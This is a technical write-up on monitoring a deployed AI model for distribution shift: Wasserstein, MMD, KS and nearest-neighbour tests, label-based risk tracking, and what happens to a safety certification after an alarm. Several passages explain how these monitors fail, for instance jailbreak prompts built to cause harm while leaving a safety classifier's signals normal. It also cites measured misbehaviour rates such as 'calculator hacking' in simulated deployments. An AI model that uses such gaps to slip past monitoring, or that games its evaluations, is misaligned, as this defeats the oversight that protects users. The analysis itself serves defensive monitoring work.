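| Distance | Points 2 apart | Points 20 apart |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Energy distance | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| MMD with γ = 1 | 0.420 | 0.424 |

With γ = 4 instead of 1, the MMD for the original shift falls to 0.20, even though the prompts are the same. The energy distance does grow with the gap between the points, but also with the square of the share of mass that moves. Doubling that share to 60% would double W1 and quadruple the energy distance.

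Energy distance (ED) and MMD both still give lower bounds on W1. Colasanto and colleagues prove an inequality that implies W1 ≥ ED/2. For the role-play shift this gives 0.18, which is below the certified radius of 0.21, so it would not raise an alarm. For the Gaussian kernel, every function in MMD's family has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2/γ, so W1 ≥ γ · MMD/√2. With γ = 4 this gives 0.56, well above the radius. As γ grows, the MMD bound approaches the distance between the two average embeddings. With a large γ, it therefore works well when all prompts move the same way but misses a change that leaves the average unchanged.

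A small energy distance doesn't imply a small W1, and Colasanto and colleagues show how much the two can differ. For the N points that best represent a distribution, the square root of half the energy distance shrinks as N^(−½ · (1 + 1/β)), where β is the intrinsic dimension, but W1 shrinks no faster than N^(−1/β). Ignoring constants, N = 3,000 and β = 20 give 0.015 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

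### Accurate estimates and weak tests

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that the MMD test can lose power as dimension grows, even though the error of the MMD estimate doesn't depend on dimension. An estimate that is accurate only to within 0.01 is useless for detecting a shift whose MMD is 0.001.

Reddi and colleagues trace the confusion to how earlier simulations added dimensions. Some researchers had compared two Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in every coordinate, one centred at the origin and the other at (1, 1, …, 1), so each new coordinate added evidence of the shift. Reddi and colleagues instead centre the second at (1, 0, …, 0), which keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant as dimensions are added. In this fairer comparison, power fell with dimension for every bandwidth they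 tried. The median heuristic, which sets γ to the median distance between points, gave the highest power for these Gaussians, but larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions.

With a very wide kernel, the test in effect compares the two sample means. A shift of 1 adds 1 to the squared distance between them. With 100 points per sample, chance variation in that squared distance is roughly 0.09 in 10 dimensions and 0.9 in 1,000, so a shift that is obvious in 10 dimensions is barely visible in 1,000.

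Unit-length embeddings behave better than this, because their total spread stays the same however many coordinates they have. A shift of 0.07 on the sphere in 768 dimensions is almost two standard deviations along its own direction, so MMD detects it easily. A shift is much harder to detect if it affects few prompts or lies along a direction in which the embeddings ordinarily vary a lot.

Exact MMD also needs a kernel value for every pair of points. Random Fourier features avoid this by turning each vector x into a few hundred numbers of the form cos(w · x + b), with random w and b. The squared distance between the two samples' average feature vectors approximates MMD², and the computation grows linearly with the number of prompts. Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, tested this on synthetic 768-dimensional embeddings and detected every mild and severe shift, with false-alarm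 rates of 5% to 8.5%. The perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how well the method works on real prompts, because the test used artificial shifts in the mean, which suit MMD.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on scores

If each prompt has one number, such as a safety classifier's score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is the simplest option. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution curves:

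D = max over t of |F(t) − G(t)|

When each prompt has a single score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution curves, and W1 is the area between them. If every evaluation prompt scores 0.01 and 10% of recent prompts score higher, D is 0.1 whether those prompts score 0.05 or 0.95, but W1 is 0.004 in the first case and 0.094 in the second. KS is therefore better at detecting many tiny changes in score, while W1 is better at showing how large the changes are.

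For continuous scores, the threshold for D depends only on the sample sizes. With 3,000 evaluation prompts and 10,000 recent ones, it is about 0.028 at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Some monitors apply the KS test to every coordinate of an embedding. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of coordinates, so with 768 coordinates the monitor raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.000065. Separate tests also miss changes in how coordinates vary together. If two coordinates used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, the distribution of each one can stay the same.

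### A classifier that tells old from new

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell evaluation prompts from recent ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use it as follows:

1. Split both samples in half.
2. Train the classifier on the first halves.
3. Measure its accuracy on the second halves, and use a binomial test to check whether it differs from 50%.
4. If it does, look at the prompts that the classifier most confidently labels as new.

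Step 3 has to use fresh data because of the overfitting that Leong's control experiment revealed.

In the role-play example, the best possible classifier labels every role-play prompt as new and every other prompt as old. It is right for 40% of the new prompts and 90% of the old ones, so its accuracy is 65%. With 1,000 held-out prompts, half of them new, any accuracy above about 53% is statistically significant. The best possible accuracy is always ½ + ½ · (total variation), so it does not depend on how far prompts have moved. The main advantage is step 4, because the other tests return only a number and the developer still has to find out what changed.

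### Nearest-neighbour tests

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, pool the two samples and count how many evaluation points have another evaluation point as their nearest neighbour. If nothing has changed, the expected count is

n₁ · (n₁ − 1)/(n − 1)

where n₁ is the number of evaluation points and n is the size of the pool. For two samples of 3,000 this is about 1,500. If the samples have moved apart, the count is higher. Only the order of the distances matters, so the count would be the same if every distance doubled.

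Zakharov and colleagues compared ASK-NN with other tests on Gaussian data, with 250 points per sample and 2 to 2,500 dimensions. When the mean shifted, MMD and a classical test of means did best, and ASK-NN did worse. When the second sample was more spread out than the first, ASK-NN did best, with MMD close behind and a Sinkhorn distance much weaker in high dimension. An older test that adds up matches in both samples lost almost all its power, probably because the scattered points of the second sample have their nearest neighbours in the compact first sample. Matches then become rarer in the second sample and more common in the first, and the two changes cancel.

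By the same reasoning, ASK-NN could miss a window that is less spread out than the evaluation set, though these experiments didn't include that case. It would probably miss copied jailbreaks too. If 60 of 3,000 recent prompts are copies of one text far from all others, the copies are one another's nearest neighbours, so the test doesn't count them. The count for the evaluation prompts rises by only about 15, which is less than the chance variation of roughly 30.

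On real text, the test distinguished human-written abstracts from GPT-4's, using embeddings from an E5 encoder. Its theoretical threshold gave the wrong false-alarm rate on this data, so Zakharov and colleagues had to calibrate the threshold by shuffling labels.

### What image benchmarks found

Rabanser and colleagues compared these approaches on two collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed part of a class, or made adversarial changes that fool a classifier. Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and the test samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. Running the tests on the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the images worked best overall. Domain classifiers were more useful for describing a shift than for detecting it.

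This supports monitoring a safety classifier's scores. However, Rabanser and colleagues point out that any method that reduces the data maps many different inputs to the same output, so someone can construct a shift that leaves the outputs unchanged. They thought this unlikely without an adversary and did not offer their method as a defence against attacks. Some users of a safety-critical assistant do construct such inputs deliberately.

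In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran part of the benchmark and came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original detection rates on average. Their breakdown covers tests on raw pixels and on random projections of them. With 1,000 test images, MMD detected 27% of the shifts that removed part of a class from the photographs, and KS detected at most 13%. For adversarial changes to photographs, MMD detected 7% and KS none. When only 10% of the images had noise, KS on individual pixels typically needed 10,000 images to detect it.

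### 137.5 million rows at Trendyol

Pullu and colleagues also tested detectors on 11 columns of a table from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They divided the table's 137.5 million rows into 50 consecutive batches of about 2.75 million and compared each batch with 100,000 reference rows.

The table has no outcome column, so the researchers constructed a label and added it to the vectors. At first the label followed a rule based on image similarity, which made 22% of rows positive. From 60% of the way through, they mixed in a rule based on text similarity, which would make 45% positive. The other columns did not change, so this was a conditional shift, which the detectors could find only because the vectors included the label.

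The table gives averages over four patterns of strong drift (sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring), in which 5% to 10% of labels changed.

| Detector | Drifted batches detected | False alarms | Correlation with true drift | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random features | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0.94 | 2.7 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 82.7% | about 10% | 0.82 | 5.5 |

The difference in false alarms is not good evidence that MMD is the better statistic. Pullu and colleagues calibrated MMD's threshold on 29 batches from before the drift, some of which also count towards its false-alarm rate, but they gave the sliced distance a fixed, uncalibrated threshold of 0.05. They also ran each scenario only once. In the sudden scenario, the rates correspond to one false alarm in 29 batches for MMD and three for the sliced distance, too few to show which has the lower rate.

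Three other tests raised alarms on nearly every batch, drifted or not. KS failed because two columns of identification numbers differed between the reference rows and every batch by a gap of about 0.20, while the drift caused a gap of about 0.06 in the label. Adding account numbers or timestamps to a monitor's input would risk the same failure. Exact MMD also failed, although it used the same code that had worked on the images. Pullu and colleagues suspect its small subsamples of 3,000 rows and a bandwidth that varied between batches.

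Under weak drift, where fewer than 0.6% of labels changed over the whole table, MMD detected no drifted batches. The sliced distance detected 10% to 17%, about the same as its false-alarm rate. Once fully under way, the weak drift raised the share of positive labels by about 0.6 percentage points, more than four times the sampling error of the reference share. Ignoring natural variation between batches, comparing the two shares would probably have revealed the drift. The assistant's margin is smaller, at 0.35 points. If a developer has labels, a direct estimate of the harm rate is far more sensitive than a general drift detector that includes the label as one column among many.

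### Prompts and safety classifiers

Leong's experiments are closer to the assistant's case. Leong's monitor applies KS to the scores of a safety classifier, comparing a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 prompts with a fixed reference. Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of shift: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in mixed languages, harmful text inside long conversations, public jailbreaks, and prompts with optimised adversarial suffixes. Each combination was run 20 times at each window length, for a total of 800 runs.

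In 694 runs (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift began and a parallel stream without a shift stayed quiet. Every shifted stream eventually raised an alarm, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or in the parallel stream. With a window of 100, the alarm came after 40 shifted prompts on average. The fastest classifier depended on the type of shift. For paraphrases, the alarm came after 28 prompts with DeBERTa's scores and 86 with ShieldGemma's. For adversarial suffixes, it came after 37 with DeBERTa's and 28 with ShieldGemma's.

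These shifts are constructed and large. Each stream switches abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the scores change even if the classifier works perfectly. The results measure how quickly KS detects a large increase in harmful prompts, not how well it detects a loss of accuracy.

Smaller shares of shifted prompts are much harder to detect. In a simulation where the share stayed constant, KS needed it to be at least 20% to detect the shift in 80% of streams. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations over time, needed only 4%, and detected the shift after about 930 prompts. But on mixed harmless traffic, two runs of the CUSUM experiment gave different results, and in one of them nearly every stream raised a false alarm. The forum jailbreak from the earlier example makes up 2% of traffic, which is below both limits.

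The KS false alarm rate rose 5.4-fold, from 4.3% to 23.4%, on mixed traffic that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibration brought the rate down to 2.6%. A larger reference set improved detection. With 30% shifted prompts arriving gradually, KS detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams using 100 reference scores and in all 10 using 500.

Leong also ran MMD on the classifiers' internal embeddings. It detected all 120 shifted streams at the first full window of 100 prompts, with false-alarm rates from 0% to 10% depending on the classifier. That window contained only shifted prompts, whereas the KS window could still contain old ones, so the two methods' detection times are not comparable. MMD detected every shift equally fast, so its detection times could not be used to judge how serious each shift was.

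### Choosing a detector

For every detector in the table, the developer should set the threshold on representative traffic, for example by shuffling labels.

| Question | Data | Detector | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs still within the certified radius? | A single score, or prompts sorted into a few groups | W1 with a confidence interval | Needs a valid L |
| Have the inputs left the radius? | High-dimensional embeddings | Lower bound on W1 from MMD with a wide kernel | Misses shifts that leave the average embedding unchanged |
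| Has anything changed? | Embeddings of a few thousand prompts | MMD or energy distance | Weak on small or rare shifts |
| Has anything changed? | Millions of rows | MMD with random features, or sliced Wasserstein | Irrelevant columns can hide the shift |
| Have a filter's scores changed? | One score per prompt | KS, or W1 if the size of the change matters | Misses attacks that the filter scores as ordinary prompts |
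| Which prompts are new? | Text or embeddings, with enough prompts to hold half back | Domain classifier | Accuracy is unrelated to distance |
| Has traffic become more varied? | Embeddings | ASK-NN | Probably misses copied prompts |
| Has the harm rate changed? | Graded replies | Direct estimate of the harm rate | Grading is slow and expensive |

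## Whether a larger distance means less safety

The bound L · W1 limits how much the harm rate can rise when inputs move a given distance. It doesn't imply that the rate rises at all, and nobody knows L for a deployed language model. A developer who treats a growing distance as a warning sign is assuming that models fail more often as their inputs move away from the data they were trained or tested on. The evidence for this is good in image classification but weak and mixed for text.

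### Where failures rise with distance

In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator, which turns a random vector into an image, to make images that differ from a training set by a controlled amount. They trained classifiers on images from one region of the vector space and tested them on images from regions that overlapped less and less with it. Accuracy fell steadily as the overlap shrank, even though the shifted images looked almost the same to a person.

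The measure of shift was the average distance from each new image to its nearest training image, a lower bound on the plug-in estimate of W1. On the CIFAR-10 versions of the images, the drop in accuracy was mostly linear in this distance.

The slope of that line depended on the model. Classifiers trained on randomly altered copies of the images lost less accuracy over the same distance. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference, while a classifier trained on images from the whole vector space lost no accuracy. The slope is similar to L, but it describes typical behaviour under one family of shifts, all of which lead away from the training images. It doesn't give an upper limit on the loss under a different kind of shift, and a developer can't use one model's slope for another model.

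An earlier study, *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023), used the distance of single images from the training data to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels. Existing methods relied on the classifier's confidence, which becomes unreliable on unfamiliar images. Roschewitz and Glocker computed each image's average distance to its 25 nearest training images in the classifier's embedding space. If this distance exceeded the 99th percentile for familiar data, they counted the image as misclassified, however confident the classifier was. Over 13 image tasks, this reduced the error of the accuracy estimates by a median of 27% compared with the best earlier method.

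Later studies have found similar links in other fields, with different distances:

- *TabMF* (2026) represents a whole table of data as one vector. Over nine prediction tasks, the distance between the vectors for the original and shifted data had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the published loss of accuracy. Nine tasks are few, and the distance is not a Wasserstein distance.
- *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) studies neural networks that imitate climate models. Errors grew with the energy distance between training and test climates, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.57. Distance therefore accounts for at most about a third of the variation in the logarithm of the error.
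- *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) does use a Wasserstein distance, between groups of graphs (networks of nodes and links). It correlated significantly with test loss over 12 pairs of groups. The pairs come from only four groups, however, so they are not independent.
- *SOTAlign* (2026) reports a strong correlation between sliced Wasserstein distance and performance in matching images with texts. The distances are between sets of training data, so the result helps with choosing training data and says little about deployment.

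A second change can easily obscure the effect of distance on performance. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) tested a learned traffic-light controller on real-world traffic scenarios. The controller let fewer vehicles through as the distance from its training traffic grew, but the scenarios also differed in the total number of vehicles. Further tests varied one factor at a time. With the number of vehicles fixed, performance still fell as distance grew. With the distribution fixed, performance was best at about 4,000 vehicles, as in training, and fell with more or fewer. A monitor that tracked only the distribution would have missed the drop in performance caused by the number of vehicles.

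### Detectors of AI-written text

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found no such link for text. They trained five detectors to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested them on answers from five other language models. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. If a larger distance meant worse performance, the detectors should have done worst on the models whose text was furthest from ChatGPT's.

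To measure these distances, Baidya and colleagues embedded the texts with the encoder DeBERTa-v3 and kept 64 principal components. They treated each model's vectors as a Gaussian distribution and computed W2 with the formula used for Fréchet scores. This approximation does not detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged, such as a small separate cluster whose effect on both is offset by changes elsewhere.

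The rank correlation between W2 and the loss of AUROC was −0.37 on one collection of questions (p = 0.07) and −0.32 on the other (p = 0.12). Neither is statistically significant, but both are negative, and a positive correlation was expected. Baidya and colleagues also report identical correlations for a Fréchet distance, but these add no evidence because that distance is the square of W2 and ranks the models in the same order.

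Even these p-values overstate the evidence, because they are calculated as if the 25 combinations of detector and language model were separate observations, when all five detectors share the same five distances. The table shows those distances on the first collection, with the losses for the detector based on BERT, an older encoder.

| Source of the text | W2 from ChatGPT | Loss of AUROC (BERT detector) |
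|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.633 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.682 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.808 | 0.023 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.822 | −0.003 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.934 | 0.006 |

For this detector alone, the rank correlation is −0.8. With five points, a correlation at least that strong in either direction arises by chance 13% of the time. The DeBERTa-based detector did better on the new sources than on ChatGPT, but this improvement shrank as distance grew in all four published cases. Five source models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results don't support a positive one.

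Baidya and colleagues suggest that detectors make the most errors on text close to ChatGPT's. Another explanation is the direction in which a language model differs from ChatGPT. Writing more like a person makes its text harder to detect, and writing less like one makes it easier, but W2 from ChatGPT can be the same in both cases.

The subject and style of the questions mattered more than which model wrote the answers. On the second collection, the DeBERTa detector's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61 for every source model, which is close to guessing.

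### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

The deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues offer indirect evidence for chatbots. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For three new models, they compared the forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the real rates. Most of the 60 forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, and forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

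That correlation mainly shows that the simulation distinguishes common misbehaviours from rare ones. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and the preregistered test found no overall advantage. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. The hypothetical assistant's limit of 1% is only 2.5 times its measured rate, so errors of this size would be too large for its certification.

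Williams and colleagues separated the effect of the test environment from the effect of changed prompts. Changing the prompts altered rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. To measure the effect of the environment, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and compared the simulated rate with the real one.

The largest total error, a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. The two effects can also partly cancel each other.

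The W1 distance between old and new conversations could help explain only the smaller part of that worst error. The larger part comes from conditional shift, because the same conversation led to different behaviour in the test environment and in production.

Forecasts were worse with older prompts. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. This fits the idea that forecasts improve as test prompts come closer to deployment prompts, but a comparison of two datasets doesn't show how much accuracy falls at a given distance.

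### Certificates that failed after a shift

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, certified classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough, with a target of at least 90% of those answers being correct. In one experiment, the classifiers sorted users' requests by intent, and the researchers raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents from 6.25% in the original evaluation pool to 30%. Under the old confidence threshold, only 75.3% of answers were correct.

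An input distance might well have detected this shift. If the unfamiliar requests lay 1 unit from the others, raising their share from 6.25% to 30% would give a W1 of 0.24. Priye and colleagues also showed that knowing the new proportions makes it possible to correct for the shift. After they reweighted the calibration data by the exact proportions, 93.5% of the classifier's answers were correct, but it answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of those right, which was still below the target.

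In a second experiment, Priye and colleagues left the inputs unchanged but turned some confident correct answers into errors. This is a conditional shift, so only labels can reveal it. Their monitor labelled 5% of traffic and corrected for repeated checks. When the shift affected 2.5% of outcomes, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) describes a similar failure in power grids. Grid operators need to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. Simulating every possible outage is slow, so they compute a quick danger score for each and skip the outages with low scores. Manoharan calibrated a cutoff on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload. As the grids came under more stress,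 the actual share reached 50% to 86% on two of the three test grids but stayed within the limit on the third.

The difference was in how well the score worked under stress. On the largest grid, it predicted no overload for nearly all the outages that would cause one. The chance of an overload at a given score had changed, so comparing old and new scores would have been a poor way to judge the danger.

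Results from the third grid show that a large distance can also exaggerate the danger. In a separate test with heavier loads, Manoharan replaced the usual control rule with one that minimises cost. The average danger score rose from 3.75 to 8.71, so W1 between the old and new scores was at least 4.96, which is more than the original average score. Yet only 16.6% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload, just above the 15% limit.

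On the largest grid, changing the controller raised the share to 67.1%. Recalibrating the cutoff on a fresh random sample of simulated outages in each time window reduced the share to 1.1% on that grid and to 4.3% on the third grid.

### A rare request that uses up the margin

In all these cases, failures were common enough to measure easily. The assistant's certification concerns an event that occurs in 0.4% of replies, which makes the link with distance weaker still. Suppose a new kind of request appears after release, makes up 1.2% of traffic, and leads to harm half the time. The other 98.8% of prompts are as before. The overall harm rate is then

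0.988 × 0.4% + 0.012 × 50% = 0.995%

This uses up practically the whole distance between the measured rate and the 1% limit. On the unit sphere, where points are at most 2 units apart, the shift adds at most

W1 ≤ 0.012 × 2 = 0.024

If the true harm rate in evaluation was 0.65%, the upper bound, an even smaller share, 0.7%, is enough to bring the harm rate to the limit, and W1 is then at most 0.014.

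With an assumed L of 0.05, the certified radius is 0.07, and a W1 of 0.024 lies well inside it. The bound allows a rise of at most 0.05 × 0.024, or 0.12 percentage points. The actual rise is 0.595 points, about five times as much.

As with the odd string from the forum, the chance of harm for each prompt has not changed, so the false premise is the assumed value of L. A rise of 0.00595 over a distance of at most 0.024 requires an L of at least 0.00595/0.024, or about 0.25. With that value, the certified radius is 0.014, and the shift lies outside it.

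A different embedding would not solve the problem, because L · W1 must be at least 0.595 percentage points whatever the distance between the new requests and ordinary prompts. If that distance were only 0.5 units, for example, W1 would fall to 0.006 and the required L would rise to about 1.

The next table compares this shift with two harmless ones. All the numbers are invented.

| Change in traffic | Share of traffic | Distance moved | W1 (at most) | Overall harm rate |
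|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dangerous request, as far away as possible | 1.2% | 2 | 0.024 | 0.995% |
| The same request, close to ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.995% |
| The usual questions, now in Portuguese | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40% |
| A new topic that never leads to harm | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.32% |

The harmless changes can raise W1 at least eight times as much as the dangerous ones. The Portuguese row is valid only if the assistant is as safe in Portuguese as in its usual language, which the developer would have to check by grading replies.

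This also helps explain why image classifiers gave different results. Their accuracy depends on every image in the test set, and a shift that alters all the images can cause errors throughout. The average loss will then probably rise with the average distance the images move. The assistant's harm rate depends on a small fraction of prompts, while W1 averages over all of them.

Comparing by component would work better in this example, because a window of 10,000 prompts contains about 120 of the new requests and the 3,000 evaluation prompts contain none. Somebody would still have to grade the replies to find out that half of them are harmful.

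### Tracking the harm rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore shifts that leave performance intact. They test whether the risk, meaning the average loss, has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. For the assistant, the loss is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, so the risk is the harm rate. The test has three steps:

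1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the risk from the labelled evaluation data.
2. After each new labelled example from deployment, use a confidence sequence to compute a lower bound on the risk there.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The developer can also use a fixed threshold such as 1%, which makes step 1 unnecessary. The test still works if the distribution keeps changing or the labels arrive late, but the loss must be bounded.

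Grading the replies takes the most effort. If the limit on the harm rate is 1%, a single test planned for a fixed date, with a 5% false-alarm rate, needs about 9,000 randomly chosen replies to detect a rate of 1.27% four times out of five. Detecting a rate of 2% takes about 900. A team that grades 500 replies a day would need 18 days to detect the 1.27% rate and two days to detect the 2% rate. A test that allows continuous checking generally needs more replies.

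If the distribution keeps changing, the guarantee applies to the average risk since monitoring began, so a long safe period can hide a later rise. Suppose the first 10,000 graded replies have a harm rate of 0.4%, and the rate then jumps to 1.27%. The running average doesn't reach 1% until the team has graded another 22,000 replies.

Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. False alarms are then measured by the average time until one occurs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method and shows that its expected detection delay is shorter when risk rises more.

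With either method, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the harm rate is below the limit, because the team may have graded too few replies.

### Betting tests that adapt to mild shifts

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *WATCH* that direct risk tracking tends to detect harmful shifts more slowly than betting tests do. But ordinary betting tests also raise alarms on harmless changes. The WATCH method adjusts for a mild covariate shift before betting.

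Each labelled example gets a score for how badly the model predicted it, such as the difference between the prediction and the true value. The method then computes a p-value for each new example:

p = total weight of the examples whose score is at least as high as the new one

The examples are the labelled calibration data and the new example, and their weights add up to 1. The software breaks ties at random. All weights are equal when there is no shift, but if younger patients become more common, calibration examples from young patients get more weight. As long as the weights are right and the chance of each outcome for a given patient hasn't changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nobody can profit by betting on them.

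Each step multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + ε · (p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the wealth grows when p-values are small, which happens when the model does worse than expected.

A second bettor watches only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH begins to adjust the weights. Comparing the two bettors also helps to diagnose an alarm, as Prinster and colleagues illustrate with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection:

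- If somewhat younger patients arrive, new weights can correct for the change, and the main bettor makes no profit.
- If the patients are much older than anyone in the calibration data, no weights can correct for the change. Both bettors profit, which suggests an extreme covariate shift.
- If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, only the main bettor profits. This points to a conditional shift.

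In simulations with 20 random seeds per scenario, WATCH responded in these three ways on average. Prinster and colleagues also report that it outperformed earlier methods on real datasets.

The method requires labels, and its weights depend on estimates of how much more common each input has become. Leong's experiments showed that such estimates can collapse for 768-dimensional embeddings. The false-alarm guarantee also needs a technical assumption that earlier versions of the paper omitted.

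This betting rule also responds weakly to rare harm. One harmful reply can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, even though such replies make up only 0.4% of the evaluation set. The developer would need a rule that multiplies the wealth by much more when a p-value is very small. With ε = 1, the wealth can also grow when the model does better than expected, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that risk has increased.

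### Judging a model without deployment labels

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a classifier has lost accuracy without labels from deployment. The method takes 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its two most likely answers. A logistic regression, trained on separate labelled data, uses these signals to predict whether the classifier is right. The method then compares the classifier's average predicted accuracy on the test data with that on the deployment data.

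The comparison is a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than an allowed margin. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data contradict this assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This suits certification better than starting from the assumption that the model is safe, because a shortage of data can't count as evidence of safety.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions. Accuracy fell by more than 3 percentage points in about 8,400 of them, and the filter never returned "suitable" in those cases. It made some mistakes when the fall was smaller. On online comments labeled for toxicity, 93% of its decisions were correct.

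The assistant's margin is 0.35 points, so a resolution of about 3 points is far too coarse. The 12 harmful replies in the evaluation are also too few to train a reliable predictor of failure. The published filter works only for classifiers, so a developer would need different signals for free-form text.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the predicted accuracies are on average. If the predictor overestimates accuracy more on the new data than on the old, the filter can approve an unsuitable model. Pouget and colleagues correct for this with a small labelled sample from deployment:

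corrected margin = margin + overestimate on test data − overestimate on new data

Suppose, for example, that a similar filter predicts the assistant's rate of harmless replies, and overestimates it by 0.1 points on the evaluation set and by 0.4 points in deployment. The margin then shrinks from 0.35 points to 0.05. Measuring errors this small would take thousands of graded replies. Pouget and colleagues offer no limit on wrong approvals without the correction or some other assurance that the predictor is well calibrated.

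The filter also assumes that there is no conditional shift and that users provide representative data without trying to deceive it. Jailbreaks can violate the second assumption, because attackers can look for prompts that cause harm but leave the signals normal.

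## What to do with the certification after an alarm

A large distance is weak evidence of harm, so an alarm should start an investigation. Based on the findings, the developer decides whether to keep, narrow, recalculate or replace the certification, or to take the assistant out of service.

### Ruling out data faults

The cheapest explanation to check is a fault in the monitor itself.

1. Embed a few hundred stored evaluation prompts again. If the new vectors differ from the stored ones by more than rounding error, somebody has changed the encoder, the tokenizer or the scaling.
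2. Compare the window with the service's own records. Missing regions, duplicated batches, empty prompts and a new cut-off length all point to logging.
3. Compute the share of each language and product. If Portuguese has doubled, find out whether new users have arrived or another region's logs have gone missing.

Real growth in Portuguese prompts is not a fault, and the certification may not cover it. A fault on the path to the assistant also counts as a real change if it alters the inputs the assistant receives. For example, a software update might cut off the end of long prompts before they reach the assistant.

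*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), explains why this step can take time. Errors in data preparation can pass unnoticed into a model that has no fault of its own, so the symptom may appear far from the cause. Most tools automate detection but leave much of the investigation and response to people.

### Finding the prompts that moved

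The optimal coupling shows where the distance comes from. With m prompts in the window, the average distance travelled by the mass that arrives at recent prompt j is

c_j = m · Σ_i T_ij · d_ij

T_ij is the mass that the transport plan moves from evaluation prompt i to recent prompt j, and d_ij is the distance between them. The average of the c_j is the plug-in estimate of W1, so sorting the recent prompts by c_j shows which ones contribute most to the estimate.

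In the role-play example, role-play prompts rise from 10% to 40% of a window of 10,000. The evaluation set has enough role-play mass for only 1,000 of the 4,000 recent role-play prompts. The remaining mass has to come from 2 units away, so c_j averages 1.5 for role-play prompts and 0 for all others. A search for outliers would find none, because every role-play prompt has an identical neighbour in the evaluation set.

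An exact solver may give 3,000 of these prompts a distance of 2 and the other 1,000 a distance of 0. Which prompts fall in which group is arbitrary, so the developer should cluster the window and average the distances c_j within each cluster. On real embeddings, even unaffected prompts have roughly the null distance, so the developer can compute the same averages for a held-out part of the evaluation set and subtract them from the window's averages.

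People then read some prompts from the clusters with the largest excess and grade a random sample of the replies. Suppose one cluster contains the new dangerous request from the previous section, with 120 prompts in the window, or 1.2% of traffic. If 15 of 30 graded replies are harmful, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the cluster's harm rate is 34%. The cluster then adds at least 0.41 percentage points to the overall rate, which is more than the margin of 0.35. Thirty labels are enough here because the graders used the coupling to choose which cluster to sample.

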